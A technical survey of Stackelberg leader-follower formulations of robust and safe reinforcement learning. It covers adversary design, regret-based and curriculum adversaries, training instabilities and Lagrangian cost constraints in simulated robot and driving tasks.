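# Stackelberg Formulations of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Their Training Instabilities

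## Leader-follower games and safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program might steer a car, balance a walking robot or route network traffic. It usually learns in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and then has to work in conditions that differ slightly from the simulated ones. The robot may be heavier, the road may be wetter, or the motors may respond late. One way to prepare the program for these differences is to train it against an adversary that looks for ways to make it fail.

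A Stackelberg formulation gives the contest between a program and its adversary a fixed order of moves. The program is the leader and commits to a decision rule first. The adversary is the follower, which sees that rule and responds as harmfully as its powers allow. Training searches for the rule that does best against such a response. This training is often difficult, and runs can cycle, diverge, collapse after early progress, or end very differently from one random seed to the next.

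### Policies, returns and critics

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π picks an action in every state, or a probability distribution over actions if it randomises. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and training tries to raise the expected return

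$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example of a corridor with three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the walker always steps right, the value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. The value of the first cell is 0.857, which is lower because the reward comes at least one step later.

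In the systems covered here, the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises expected return fastest. The training program estimates it from sampled episodes, making an action more probable when it led to a better result than expected. The expectation comes from the critic, a second network that estimates future return. *TSC* (2026), a leader-follower method for driving in traffic, proves that when the critic's predictions are correct, the policy's update is a noisy step toward higher expected return. If the critic is inaccurate, this guarantee no longer holds, and the update may point in the wrong direction.

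### Robust and safe are different aims

Robust reinforcement learning aims for a good return in the worst environment from a set of possible ones. Suppose action *a* yields 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and nothing otherwise, while action *b* yields 10 with a probability of exactly 0.7. At the midpoint probability of 0.75, *a* is worth 7.5 and *b* is worth 7, but in the worst case *a* is worth 6, so the robust choice is *b*. Garrido-Merchán uses this example to point out that more data about the average outcome of *a* would not settle the matter, because the robust criterion ranks actions by their worst case.

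Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which measures harm such as collisions or overheating. In the standard version, the constrained Markov decision process, the policy maximises return while keeping expected cost within a limit, $J_c(\pi)\le d$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows limits on the probability of a violation and limits that hold in every state. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for hard constraints, notes that most earlier work tolerates some cost, for instance 25 in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and objects that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in a truly safety-critical system. It sets its own limit at zero, and since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means the policy has no chance of entering an unsafe state.

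A policy can be robust without being safe, or the reverse. If the reward for speed is large enough, the policy with the best worst-case return may still crash occasionally. A policy that stays within its cost limit in the simulator may exceed it once the friction changes. A leader-follower game with an adversary and no cost limit therefore provides robustness, but it provides safety only to the extent that the reward already penalises every harm that matters.

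### The game and its origin

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the leader-follower game in 1934, in a book on market structure. Two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as total output rises. One firm sets its output first, and the other observes it and responds. Suppose the price is 4,000 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the leader makes *q*, the follower earns most by making (4,000 − *q*)/2. The leader can work this out in advance, so it makes 2,000 and the follower makes 1,000. The leader earns 2 million and the follower 1 million. If both firms had to choose at the same time, each would make about 1,333 and earn about 1.78 million.

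The leader's advantage depends on its being unable to change its output after the follower chooses. Once the follower has chosen an output of 1,000, the leader would do better to cut its own to 1,500, and a follower that foresaw the cut would have produced more.

For two policies with parameters θ (leader) and ψ (follower), the same structure is a nested optimisation:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta,\psi^*(\theta))\quad\text{where}\quad \psi^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\psi}F(\theta,\psi).$$

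Here *J* is the leader's return and *F* is the follower's objective. The inner problem finds the follower's best response to a fixed leader. The outer problem finds a leader with the highest return when the follower best-responds. A leader that solves the outer problem and the follower's best response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a general-sum game, *F* can be any objective. In a zero-sum game, *F* is minus *J*, so the problem simplifies to $\max_\theta\min_\psi J(\theta,\psi)$.

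A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. It suits games in which both players choose at the same time, and most earlier work on adversarial training for control, including robust adversarial reinforcement learning, aimed to find one. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that this overlooks the order of events in deployment, where engineers choose a policy before it meets a range of uncertain conditions. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, make the same point about image classification, where someone trains the classifier before an attacker picks the noise to fool it.

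A human attacker with a copy of the frozen policy can study it and look for weak points, much as the follower does in the game. When the disturbance is something like wind or worn tyres, the follower is only a way to reason about the worst case within a permitted range.

The definition does not specify which response the follower chooses when several are equally good for it. This choice can greatly affect the leader's return in a general-sum game, but not in a zero-sum game, where responses that are equal for the follower are also equal for the leader. The optimistic convention assumes that the follower chooses the tied response that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic convention assumes that it chooses the worst. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) finds optimism reasonable with a single follower, since that follower is indifferent, but adopts pessimism for games with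 many followers. Huang and colleagues use the pessimistic definition even with one follower, which seems right when the follower represents everything that might go wrong.

### Why the order of moves matters

In a zero-sum game with two choices for each player, the leader picks a row and wants a high payoff. The follower picks the column that gives the leader the lowest payoff.

| | Left column | Right column |
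|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | 0 |
| Second row | 1 | 2 |

If the leader must commit to one row, the first row yields 0, because the follower answers with the right column, and the second yields 1, because the follower answers with the left. The leader can therefore secure at most 1, the largest of the row minima, which is called the max-min value. If the leader moves second instead, it takes 3 against the left column and 2 against the right, so the follower commits to the right column and the leader receives 2, the min-max value. Moving second can never hurt in a zero-sum game, since the second mover knows more, so max-min is never larger than min-max. In this game it is smaller by 1.

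This table has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If play starts in the first row and left column, the follower does better by switching to the right column. The leader then does better by switching to the second row, the follower by switching back to the left column, and the leader by returning to the first row. If the players keep responding to each other in this way, they cycle through all four cells indefinitely.

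The gap closes if both players can randomise. If the leader plays the first row with probability *p*, its average payoff is 1 + 2*p* against the left column and 2 − 2*p* against the right. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, where the leader receives 1.5 on average whatever the follower does. The follower can also hold the leader to an average of 1.5 by choosing each column half the time. With randomisation, the value of the game is therefore 1.5 regardless of who commits first.

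This works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the row the leader draws. In some formulations, such as the one in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), the follower observes the leader's actual action at every step before choosing its own. A leader that played the first row with probability one quarter and the second with probability three quarters would then get 0 from the first and 1 from the second, an average of 0.75. It would do better to always play the second row and get 1. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, in its own game of this kind, the leader always has an optimal policy that does not randomise.

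*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) also shows that the adversary's powers matter, by comparing two ways of interfering with a robot's actions. If the adversary takes over completely with a fixed probability at each step, a deterministic policy is optimal and there is no gap. If it instead blends its own action into the robot's, the best policy may have to randomise, because the harm depends on both actions together, as in the table.

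### Why neural networks can bring the gap back

Mixing works because the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities. More generally, the minimax theorem guarantees that max-min equals min-max when the payoff is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's, and the choices range over suitable convex sets. But training a neural network means choosing its weights, and return is neither concave nor convex in them. The theorem therefore does not apply, even if the network outputs a probability distribution over actions. For example, averaging the weights of two good driving policies, one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes on the right, may produce a policy that cannot drive at all.

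Jin and colleagues use the function sin(*x* + *y*) to show how much the order of play can matter. The leader chooses *x* to make it large and the follower chooses *y* to make it small, each from a full circle of angles. Whoever moves second can cancel the other's choice, so max-min is −1 and min-max is +1. The function has no pure Nash equilibrium, not even a local one in which each player considers only small changes. It does have a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the same paper proves that one always exists in a zero-sum game when the payoff is continuous and the choices form closed, bounded sets. Finding one is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time).

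The size of the gap is less clear for real networks. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, observe that a payoff can fail to be concave-convex in the weights and still be concave-convex in the functions or distributions that the networks represent. They argue that an equilibrium exists among mixtures of networks, that a mixture of fairly few networks comes close to it, and that one larger network can imitate that small mixture. A single pair of large enough networks can therefore form an approximate equilibrium. In their reinforcement learning examples, a policy receives a random input as well as the state, so one network can hold several strategies and choose among them at random. One example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that played StarCraft II.

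I would be cautious about applying this theorem to robot control. It proves that a solution exists, not that gradient training will find it, and control policies are often small. Those of Huang and colleagues mostly have two hidden layers. Still, the theorem is a reason to measure the max-min gap in a given set-up before blaming it for anything.

### What committing first is worth

In general-sum games, committing first can be an advantage, as it was for Stackelberg's firm, even though the leader gives up the second move. Huang and colleagues adapt a textbook result to state this precisely. In a sufficiently smooth game, if the follower has exactly one best response to every leader policy, the leader's return at a Stackelberg equilibrium is at least its return at the best Nash equilibrium. This is because the follower is already playing a best response at any Nash equilibrium. If that response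 is the only one, the leader can secure the same return by committing to its Nash policy, and it may do better by committing to a different one.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the leader gains by committing first instead of moving simultaneously. The leader's payoffs are (2, 4) in the first row and (1, 3) in the second, and the follower's are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first row is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so with simultaneous moves the leader plays it, the follower picks the left column, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to the second row, the follower picks the right column and the leader gets 3. (The monograph mistakenly claims that a leader without randomisation captures none of the gain.) The best commitment is an even mixture, which gives the leader 3.5 if the follower, now indifferent, picks the right column, but only 1.5 if it picks the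 left. A small error in either policy can therefore sharply reduce the leader's payoff.

The guarantee fails without unique best responses. For example, if the leader has only one available policy and the follower has two responses that are equally good for itself but worth 5 and 0 to the leader, the best Nash equilibrium gives the leader 5 and the pessimistic Stackelberg equilibrium gives it 0. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that any Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is already a Stackelberg equilibrium, so the leader gains no advantage over it. For zero-sum games that have no Nash equilibrium in pure choices, like the sine example, the sequential formulation adds a well-defined target.

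### Three sources of instability

A training run may fail because of its formulation, its optimiser or its representation. The formulation is the game's rules and rewards. In the 3-0-1-2 table, for example, players limited to pure strategies will cycle at any learning rate. The optimiser includes the update rule, the step sizes and the gradient estimates. If one player's payoff is *xy* and the other's is −*xy*, the game has an equilibrium at zero, but players who each follow their own gradient at the same time spiral away from it. The representation is the networks and their features. It can cause failure when, for example, a critic misjudges states that the adversary has only just begun to produce.

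The learning rate can change which game the players are in. Training the follower to convergence between leader updates solves the sequential game, but Garrido-Merchán stresses that updating both players at the same rate amounts to playing the simultaneous one.

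## Choosing what the adversary can do and what it is rewarded for

The designer defines the game before training starts by deciding what the adversary may change and what reward it receives. If the adversary can make every policy fail and gets the most reward for doing so, the leader has nothing to learn, even with a better optimiser.

### Forces, actions and observations

Many designs let the adversary push the robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, RARL, which treats an error in a simulator as a force that the simulator left out. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, an extra force opposes the robot's motion wherever it touches the ground. Nobody can list every such error in advance, so RARL trains against forces in general. The adversary pushes on both feet of a two-legged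 walker, on the foot of a one-legged hopper, or on the centre of a pendulum on a moving cart. The leader trains for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against a frozen leader, and the two keep alternating.

A learned adversary finds pushes that random noise would rarely produce. When the cart is moving fast and the pendulum is upright, the trained adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up to stay under the pendulum and may run off the end of its track. The leader could counter the more obvious attack, a push against the motion, by slowing down. In four simulated locomotion tasks, with 50 random seeds each, RARL's average return was higher than ordinary training's, even with no adversary at test time. RARL's best policy beat ordinary training's best on two of the tasks (5,854 against 5,418 for the two-legged walker) and was slightly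 behind on the other two. RARL's policies also performed better when the testers changed the robot's mass or the friction.

Forces are a poor model of a faulty motor or a corrupted command, so for these the adversary can interfere with the robot's actions instead. Tessler and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, the adversary takes over completely at random moments, which guards against rare but total failures. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses this version, with an adversary that performs the worst possible action with probability at most ρ. In the second, a fixed share of the adversary's action is blended into every command, which guards against a small, steady error such as a weak motor. With a share of zero, the problem reduces to ordinary training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), which proposes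 its own way of restraining a force-based adversary, notes that interference through the action has a built-in limit but is less suited to lasting disturbances of the dynamics.

The adversary can also falsify what the policy sees. In a state-adversarial decision process, the robot's true state *s* evolves by the normal physics, but the policy acts on a false state within a small distance ε of *s*. Training against this adversary guards against noisy sensors and deliberate tampering. However, two different states may look the same after falsification and require opposite actions, so a policy may have to do worse in one to do better in the other. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, recall that a single policy that is best in every state may therefore not exist. They use a narrower model in which a false observation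 never changes which action is optimal. In that model, a best robust policy exists and is also optimal without an adversary.

### A budget for the whole episode

These designs usually limit the adversary at each step, for instance to a maximum force or sensor error. The adversary can then use its full allowance at every step, which is a harsher test than most real conditions. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the adversary one budget η for the whole episode and shows exactly what level of caution that budget produces.

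At each step, their adversary multiplies the simulator's probability for each possible next state by a factor of its choice. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and no factor may exceed the remaining budget. Once the next state has occurred, the program divides the budget by that state's factor. If the adversary made a fall five times as likely and the robot falls, a fifth of the budget remains. If the robot ends up in a state that the adversary had made less likely, the budget grows.

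Let *R* be the return of a single episode. For a fixed leader policy π and the strongest adversary ν within the budget,

$$\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[R]=\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}[R\mid\pi].$$

The right-hand side is the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst 1/η of episodes when there is no adversary. Suppose a single step ends in a crash worth −1 with probability 0.1 and in success worth +1 otherwise. With a budget of 5, the adversary raises the crash probability to 0.5, so the average return is 0. Without an adversary, the worst fifth of outcomes contains all the crashes and an equal number of successes, so its average is also 0. The equality comes from a 2015 result by Chow and colleagues. Godbout and colleagues add a learned adversary and prove that when a pair of policies is close to equilibrium, the leader's tail average is close to the best possible.

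Godbout and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the shortest path to the goal runs beside lava and one move in ten goes in a random direction. Adversary budgets of 1, 25 and 100 correspond to averaging over all episodes, the worst 4 per cent and the worst 1 per cent. With larger budgets, the learned paths stayed farther from the lava, as did the exactly computed optimal paths. The adversary used most of its budget at the start, right next to the lava. With a large budget, it also made random moves rarer than usual in the open part of the grid, which built up its budget for the approach to the goal. Some of the ten runs still ended with poor policies after five million steps. A rival method with no adversary had the same problem, which Godbout and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding the goal by chance.

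The guarantee covers only outcomes that the simulator already allows, because the adversary can only reweight them. The method therefore protects against bad luck and misestimated probabilities, but not against a gust of wind that the simulator never produces. In a deterministic simulator, the adversary can do nothing. The method also needs direct access to the transition probabilities, and the proof that training reaches the equilibrium assumes convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy. Still, the budget has a clear meaning, which a force limit lacks. Pinto and colleagues also describe their adversary as selecting the worst percentiles of episodes, but they give no formula for converting a maximum force into a percentile.

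### Rewarding harm or rewarding regret

A zero-sum reward is the natural choice for studying the worst case, but it gives the adversary no reason to prefer a difficult task to an impossible one. Pinto and colleagues warned in the original RARL paper that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the leader from completing the task. *Taming the Adversary* adds that the adversary in RARL can learn faster than the leader, so the leader faces overly aggressive disturbances before it has learned the basics.

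An alternative is to reward the adversary for regret, the gap between the return that was possible and the return the leader got. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) does this in a method called PAIRED. The adversary sets the parameters of an environment, and two separate learners, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play several episodes in it. The program estimates regret as

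$$\text{regret}\approx\max_{\text{episodes}}R_{\text{antagonist}}-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{episodes}}R_{\text{protagonist}}.$$

The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. If the environment is impossible, the antagonist and protagonist both fail, and the adversary's reward is about zero. To get a higher reward, the adversary has to find an environment that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot yet. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how capable the antagonist is. If the antagonist has not learned to solve a solvable environment, the adversary gets no reward there and switches to other environments, so the protagonist never practises it.

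### The RRL-Stack objective

Huang and colleagues put harm and regret on a single scale. In their formulation, RRL-Stack, the follower's parameters ψ determine the environment, and $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return that any policy could achieve in it. The leader solves

$$\max_{\theta}\;J(\theta,\psi^*(\theta))\quad\text{where}\quad\psi^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\psi}\;\big[-\alpha J(\theta,\psi)+(1-\alpha)V^*(\psi)\big],$$

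with a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the second term disappears and the game is zero-sum. At α = 0.5 the follower's objective is half of $V^*(\psi)-J(\theta,\psi)$, so it maximises the leader's regret. At α = 0 the leader's return disappears from the objective, and the follower picks the environment in which the best possible policy does best.

An invented example with three environments shows how the weight changes the follower's choice. In the easy one, the leader currently gets 9 and the best policy gets 10. In the hard one, the leader currently gets 3 and the best policy gets 8. In the impossible one, every policy gets −20.

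| Weight α | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Follower picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | −20 | Easy |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | −4 | Hard |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Hard |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 4 | Impossible |
| 1 | −9 | −3 | 20 | Impossible |

The change between 0.5 and 0.6 comes from how the follower scores environments where every policy gets the same return *r*. Its score there is (1 − 2α)*r*, which is zero for any *r* at a weight of α = 0.5. At any higher weight, the score rises as *r* falls, so an environment with a low enough *r* becomes the follower's best choice even though no policy could do better in it.

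The exact value of $V^*$ is unknown, so Huang and colleagues train a third policy, the oracle, in whatever environment the follower currently produces, and use its return as the estimate. They also offer a way to set the weight automatically. At each iteration, the program computes one gradient that lowers the leader's return and another that raises the oracle's, then picks the weight that makes the combined gradient shortest. This roughly maximises the smaller of the two improvements. A moving average then smooths the weight.

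When the follower maximises regret but the leader maximises return, the leader can be rewarded for choosing a worse policy. Suppose the best possible return is 10 in environment A and 4 in environment B. One leader policy gets 7 in A and 2 in B, so its regrets are 3 and 2. The follower picks A, and the leader receives 7. A second policy gets 9 in A and 2.5 in B, so its regrets are 1 and 1.5. The follower picks B, and the leader receives only 2.5. The RRL-Stack objective therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second does better in both environments. PAIRED avoids this because its protagonist minimises regret, and the second policy has the smaller maximum regret. An ordinary policy gradient treats the follower as fixed, so this incentive would not affect it, but it would affect an update that anticipates the follower's response.

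### Strengthening the adversary gradually

A designer can also keep the zero-sum reward and start with a weak adversary. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, do this by controlling how often the adversary makes mistakes. Their method, QARL, gives the adversary a bonus for acting randomly. With *Q*(*s*, *b*) as the return the leader can expect if the adversary takes action *b* in state *s*, the adversary's best policy is then

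$$\nu(b\mid s)\propto\exp\!\big(-Q(s,b)/\tau\big).$$

The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. If one push would reduce the leader's return to 2 and another to 4, the adversary picks the more harmful push 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, 88 per cent at 1, and almost always at 0.1. At very high temperatures, the adversary pushes at random and the leader faces an ordinary learning problem. As the temperature approaches zero, the game approaches the original zero-sum game.

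QARL lowers the temperature automatically by drawing temperatures from a probability distribution and shifting that distribution toward zero in small steps, but only while the leader's expected return stays above a floor set by the designer. Reddi and colleagues compared QARL and RARL with ordinary training without an adversary on 15 simulated control tasks. QARL scored 4.2 per cent higher on performance and 48.7 per cent higher on robustness to changes in properties such as mass and friction. RARL scored 5.7 per cent lower on performance and 10.1 per cent higher on robustness. In a maze where the adversary blows wind at a four-legged robot, RARL settled on a poor policy, while the robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the others. It could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training.

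Whether a curriculum helps depends on which aspect of the adversary it strengthens. Reddi and colleagues also applied the same automatic scheme to the adversary's maximum force, and this version scored 14.7 per cent lower than ordinary training on performance and 3.3 per cent lower on robustness. Limiting the force seems like the more obvious approach, so designers can't assume that every gradual schedule will work.

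Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, raise the permitted sensor error gradually for a different reason. Their method estimates the return under attack from ordinary episodes, giving more weight to those that an attacked policy would be more likely to produce. If the attack changes the policy's behaviour too much, a few episodes receive nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes very noisy. Starting with small attacks keeps the policy's behaviour under attack close to its ordinary behaviour until the policy has become less sensitive.

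### When the adversary makes the task impossible

The clearest failure comes from Huang and colleagues' highway task, in which the leader drives a car up a ramp and has to merge into the main lane before the ramp ends. The adversary controls how aggressively another car in that lane accelerates. In the zero-sum version, the adversary learns to block the lane before the leader arrives. After about 20 training iterations, the leader's reward drops to the lowest possible value and stays there for the rest of training. Huang and colleagues measured this reward with the adversary switched off, so the leader, which had learned only to drive to the end of the ramp, could not merge even when nobody was blocking it.

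With α = 0.5, the adversary no longer benefits from blocking the lane, because the oracle cannot merge either. The leader learned to merge and then move straight on to the far lane, away from the other car, and this worked across a wide range of aggressiveness levels. A policy trained without an adversary learned quickly but did badly once the other car became aggressive.

This comparison does not prove that the reward made the difference, since the two versions also used different update rules for the leader. The lander task gives cleaner evidence. There, the leader lands a spacecraft while the adversary delays each command by 0 to 10 time steps. Huang and colleagues kept the update rule fixed and changed only the weight. They found that:

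- a weight of 0 gave policies that were not robust to delay;
- weights of 0.4 and 0.5 gave policies that were highly robust;
- weights of 0.6 and 1 gave overly conservative policies;
- the automatic weight did about as well as 0.4 and 0.5.

This is the same pattern as in the invented example. The range of delays may explain why even a weight of 0.6 was too high. When Huang and colleagues tested trained policies at delays longer than four steps, every method's returns were low, so more than half of the delays the adversary could choose may have been nearly impossible to handle. A narrower range might have made the higher weights usable. The evidence comes from only one task and five random seeds, and the best weight for another task could be quite different.

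### When the search gets stuck

Li and colleagues studied a less obvious failure by using four simulated robots to compare standard policy optimisation with training against the strongest adversary that falsifies observations. They then attacked each finished policy in six ways and recorded its lowest average return. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return under the worst attack.

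| Task | Standard training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary raised the worst-case return on every task, but it cut the return without an attack by 32 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that an ideal method would avoid this loss, because in their model the best robust policy is also the best policy when there is no attack.

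Li and colleagues attribute the problem to policy gradient training stopping wherever no small change to the parameters raises the objective, which may be far from the best policy. The strongest adversary barely lowers the objective for robust policies but lowers it sharply for fragile ones. A fragile region between a mediocre robust policy and a good one therefore creates a valley in the objective that gradient steps will not cross. In a small decision problem that Li and colleagues analysed, about a third of starting policies ended up at such a low-value stopping point. They also prove that the robust policies in some problems form two regions joined at a single policy, so there is almost no way to get from one to the other while staying robust.

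Their remedy, BARPO, changes what the adversary aims for. Instead of looking for the false observation that lowers the leader's return most, the adversary looks for the one that changes the leader's behaviour most. The change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\nu^{\diamond}(s)\in\arg\max_{\tilde s\,\text{near}\,s}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big).$$

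The leader still maximises its return under these false observations. Li and colleagues call the method bilevel because the two players now have different objectives. A large change in behaviour may do little harm, so the adversary is weaker, which makes the valleys shallower. The full method also includes some standard training without false observations.

The extra standard training explains only part of the improvement. Without it, BARPO's return under no attack was still 75 to 156 per cent higher than the return from training against the strongest adversary, and its worst-case return was 4 to 209 per cent higher. When Li and colleagues added the same standard training to both methods, BARPO's worst-case return was 8 to 193 per cent higher, while its return under no attack ranged from about 7 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher.

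This looks mainly like a failure of the search. Training against the strongest adversary is supposed to find the policy with the highest worst-case return, but BARPO found policies that did better under the same attacks, so the first method missed its goal. That holds even if the theory of a shared optimum does not apply to these robots, which is possible because nobody has shown that the sensor errors in the experiments never change the optimal action. The formulation also contributed, since the adversary's objective created the valleys, and Li and colleagues fixed the problem by changing that objective. In the highway task, by contrast, if the adversary can always block the lane, no search method could have found a policy that merges.

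### Recognising a formulation failure

A useful test is to freeze the adversary and train a new leader against it from scratch. In a zero-sum game, for any frozen adversary $\bar\psi$,

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\psi}J(\theta,\psi)\;\le\;\max_{\theta}J(\theta,\bar\psi).$$

If no policy can do well against this one adversary, then no policy can have a good worst-case return, and the designer has to change the game. A failed run is not quite conclusive, because the new leader may have a bad optimiser or too small a network. Trying several seeds, a larger network or a hand-written controller can help rule these out. A successful run is weaker evidence than a failed one, because the new leader may have adapted only to this one fixed opponent.

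Training curves also give some indication of whether the formulation or the optimiser is at fault. In the highway task the leader's return fell to its minimum early and stayed there, whereas cycling between the players usually makes returns rise and fall. In methods with an oracle or an antagonist, a formulation failure appears as near-zero regret with low returns for both learners. If both returns are high instead, the leader has learned to handle what the adversary can produce. If the oracle does well and the leader does not, the task is solvable and the fault probably lies in the optimiser or the representation.

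Another sign is that the failure persists across changes to the learning rates, the seeds and the number of adversary updates per leader update, but disappears when the designer reduces the adversary's powers or changes its reward. This sign is not conclusive, because the BARPO results show that changing the adversary's objective can also help a search that was stuck. The designer can check for this by testing the new policy against the original adversary. If it does better than the old policy there too, the original game had a better solution that training missed.

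### Does a weaker adversary give up the guarantee?

People train against a worst-case adversary to get a worst-case guarantee, and all these remedies may weaken that guarantee. A leader that does well against a regret-maximising or half-random adversary may still fail against one rewarded only for causing harm, which is the case that matters for a safety-critical system.

The objection is mathematically correct. A regret-maximising adversary will not choose an environment where the leader gets −50 and the best policy gets −49, even though a return of −50 may represent a serious accident. QARL's adversary can reach full strength only if the leader's return stays above the floor as the adversary gets stronger. Otherwise, the adversary stays partly random and the leader never trains against the worst case.

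In practice, full-strength training rarely provides the guarantee either. When the adversary can make the task impossible, every policy has the same worst-case return, so the guarantee is worthless. Otherwise, the guarantee requires the best leader policy and the follower's true best response, and gradient training may find neither. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that policies trained against a single adversary remained highly exploitable by new adversaries. They got more robust policies by training against a population of randomly initialised adversaries, drawing one at random each time. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that full-strength training falls short, since their weaker adversary produced higher worst-case returns.

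It therefore makes sense to use different adversaries for training and testing. Training can use whichever adversary improves the leader most, as long as the designer then freezes the leader and trains new, full-strength adversaries against it. Reddi and colleagues tested their policies this way. Such a test measures robustness but does not prove it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of one kind of attacker, with different settings, against six defences. The best settings against one defence were mostly different from the best against another, so a policy can look robust only because nobody tuned the attacker for it. They ended up using 2,328 attackers per policy, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier studies.

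On HalfCheetah, the worst-case return of a defence called WocaR-RL was 2,270 in Li and colleagues' tests but −89 in Andam and colleagues' tests. The two teams also trained it with different code and settings, so the number of attackers may explain only part of the gap. BARPO's worst-case figures come from Li and colleagues' tests, and a larger set of attackers might lower them too.

If the designer knows which disturbances are physically possible, it is often better to limit the adversary to those and keep the zero-sum reward. The worst case is then the worst that can physically happen, so a leader that fails in it has a real weakness. Regret is more useful when nobody can say in advance which situations are difficult and which are impossible, as with the behaviour of other drivers.

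## Adding safety constraints to the game

In the games described so far, the leader's only objective is its return. The usual way to also enforce a cost limit is to add another player.

### The multiplier as a player

To solve a constrained Markov decision process, most training methods combine the return $J(\pi)$ and the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ in one expression, the Lagrangian, which charges the policy a price λ for each unit of cost above the limit $d$:

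$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\pi,\lambda),\qquad L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The penalty weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing λ lowers *L* without bound, so the policy cannot be the best choice. If a policy stays within the limit, *L* is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return.

The multiplier is therefore an opponent in a zero-sum game, with a single number as its strategy. After each batch of episodes, the training program measures the cost $\hat J_c$ and takes a step of size η:

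$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big]_+,\qquad [x]_+=\max(x,0).$$

The multiplier rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The policy takes gradient steps that increase *L*. This is gradient descent-ascent, in which each player follows its own gradient and treats the other as fixed. Adding an adversary makes it a three-player game. Some methods use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier.

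### Oscillation and the PID remedy

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a return of 10 and a cost of 4, or slowly, for a return of 6 and a cost of 0. The cost limit is 2, so the best allowed policy drives fast in half its episodes and gets a return of 8. Let *p* be the share of fast episodes. With *x* = *p* − ½ and *y* = λ − 1, the Lagrangian simplifies to 8 − 4*xy*. Apart from the constants, this is the *xy* game from the first section, in which players who follow their own gradients spiral away from the equilibrium.

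The cause is a delay. The multiplier rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high multiplier then makes the policy too cautious, and the cost drops below the limit. The multiplier falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit, and by then the multiplier is so low that the policy exceeds the limit again.

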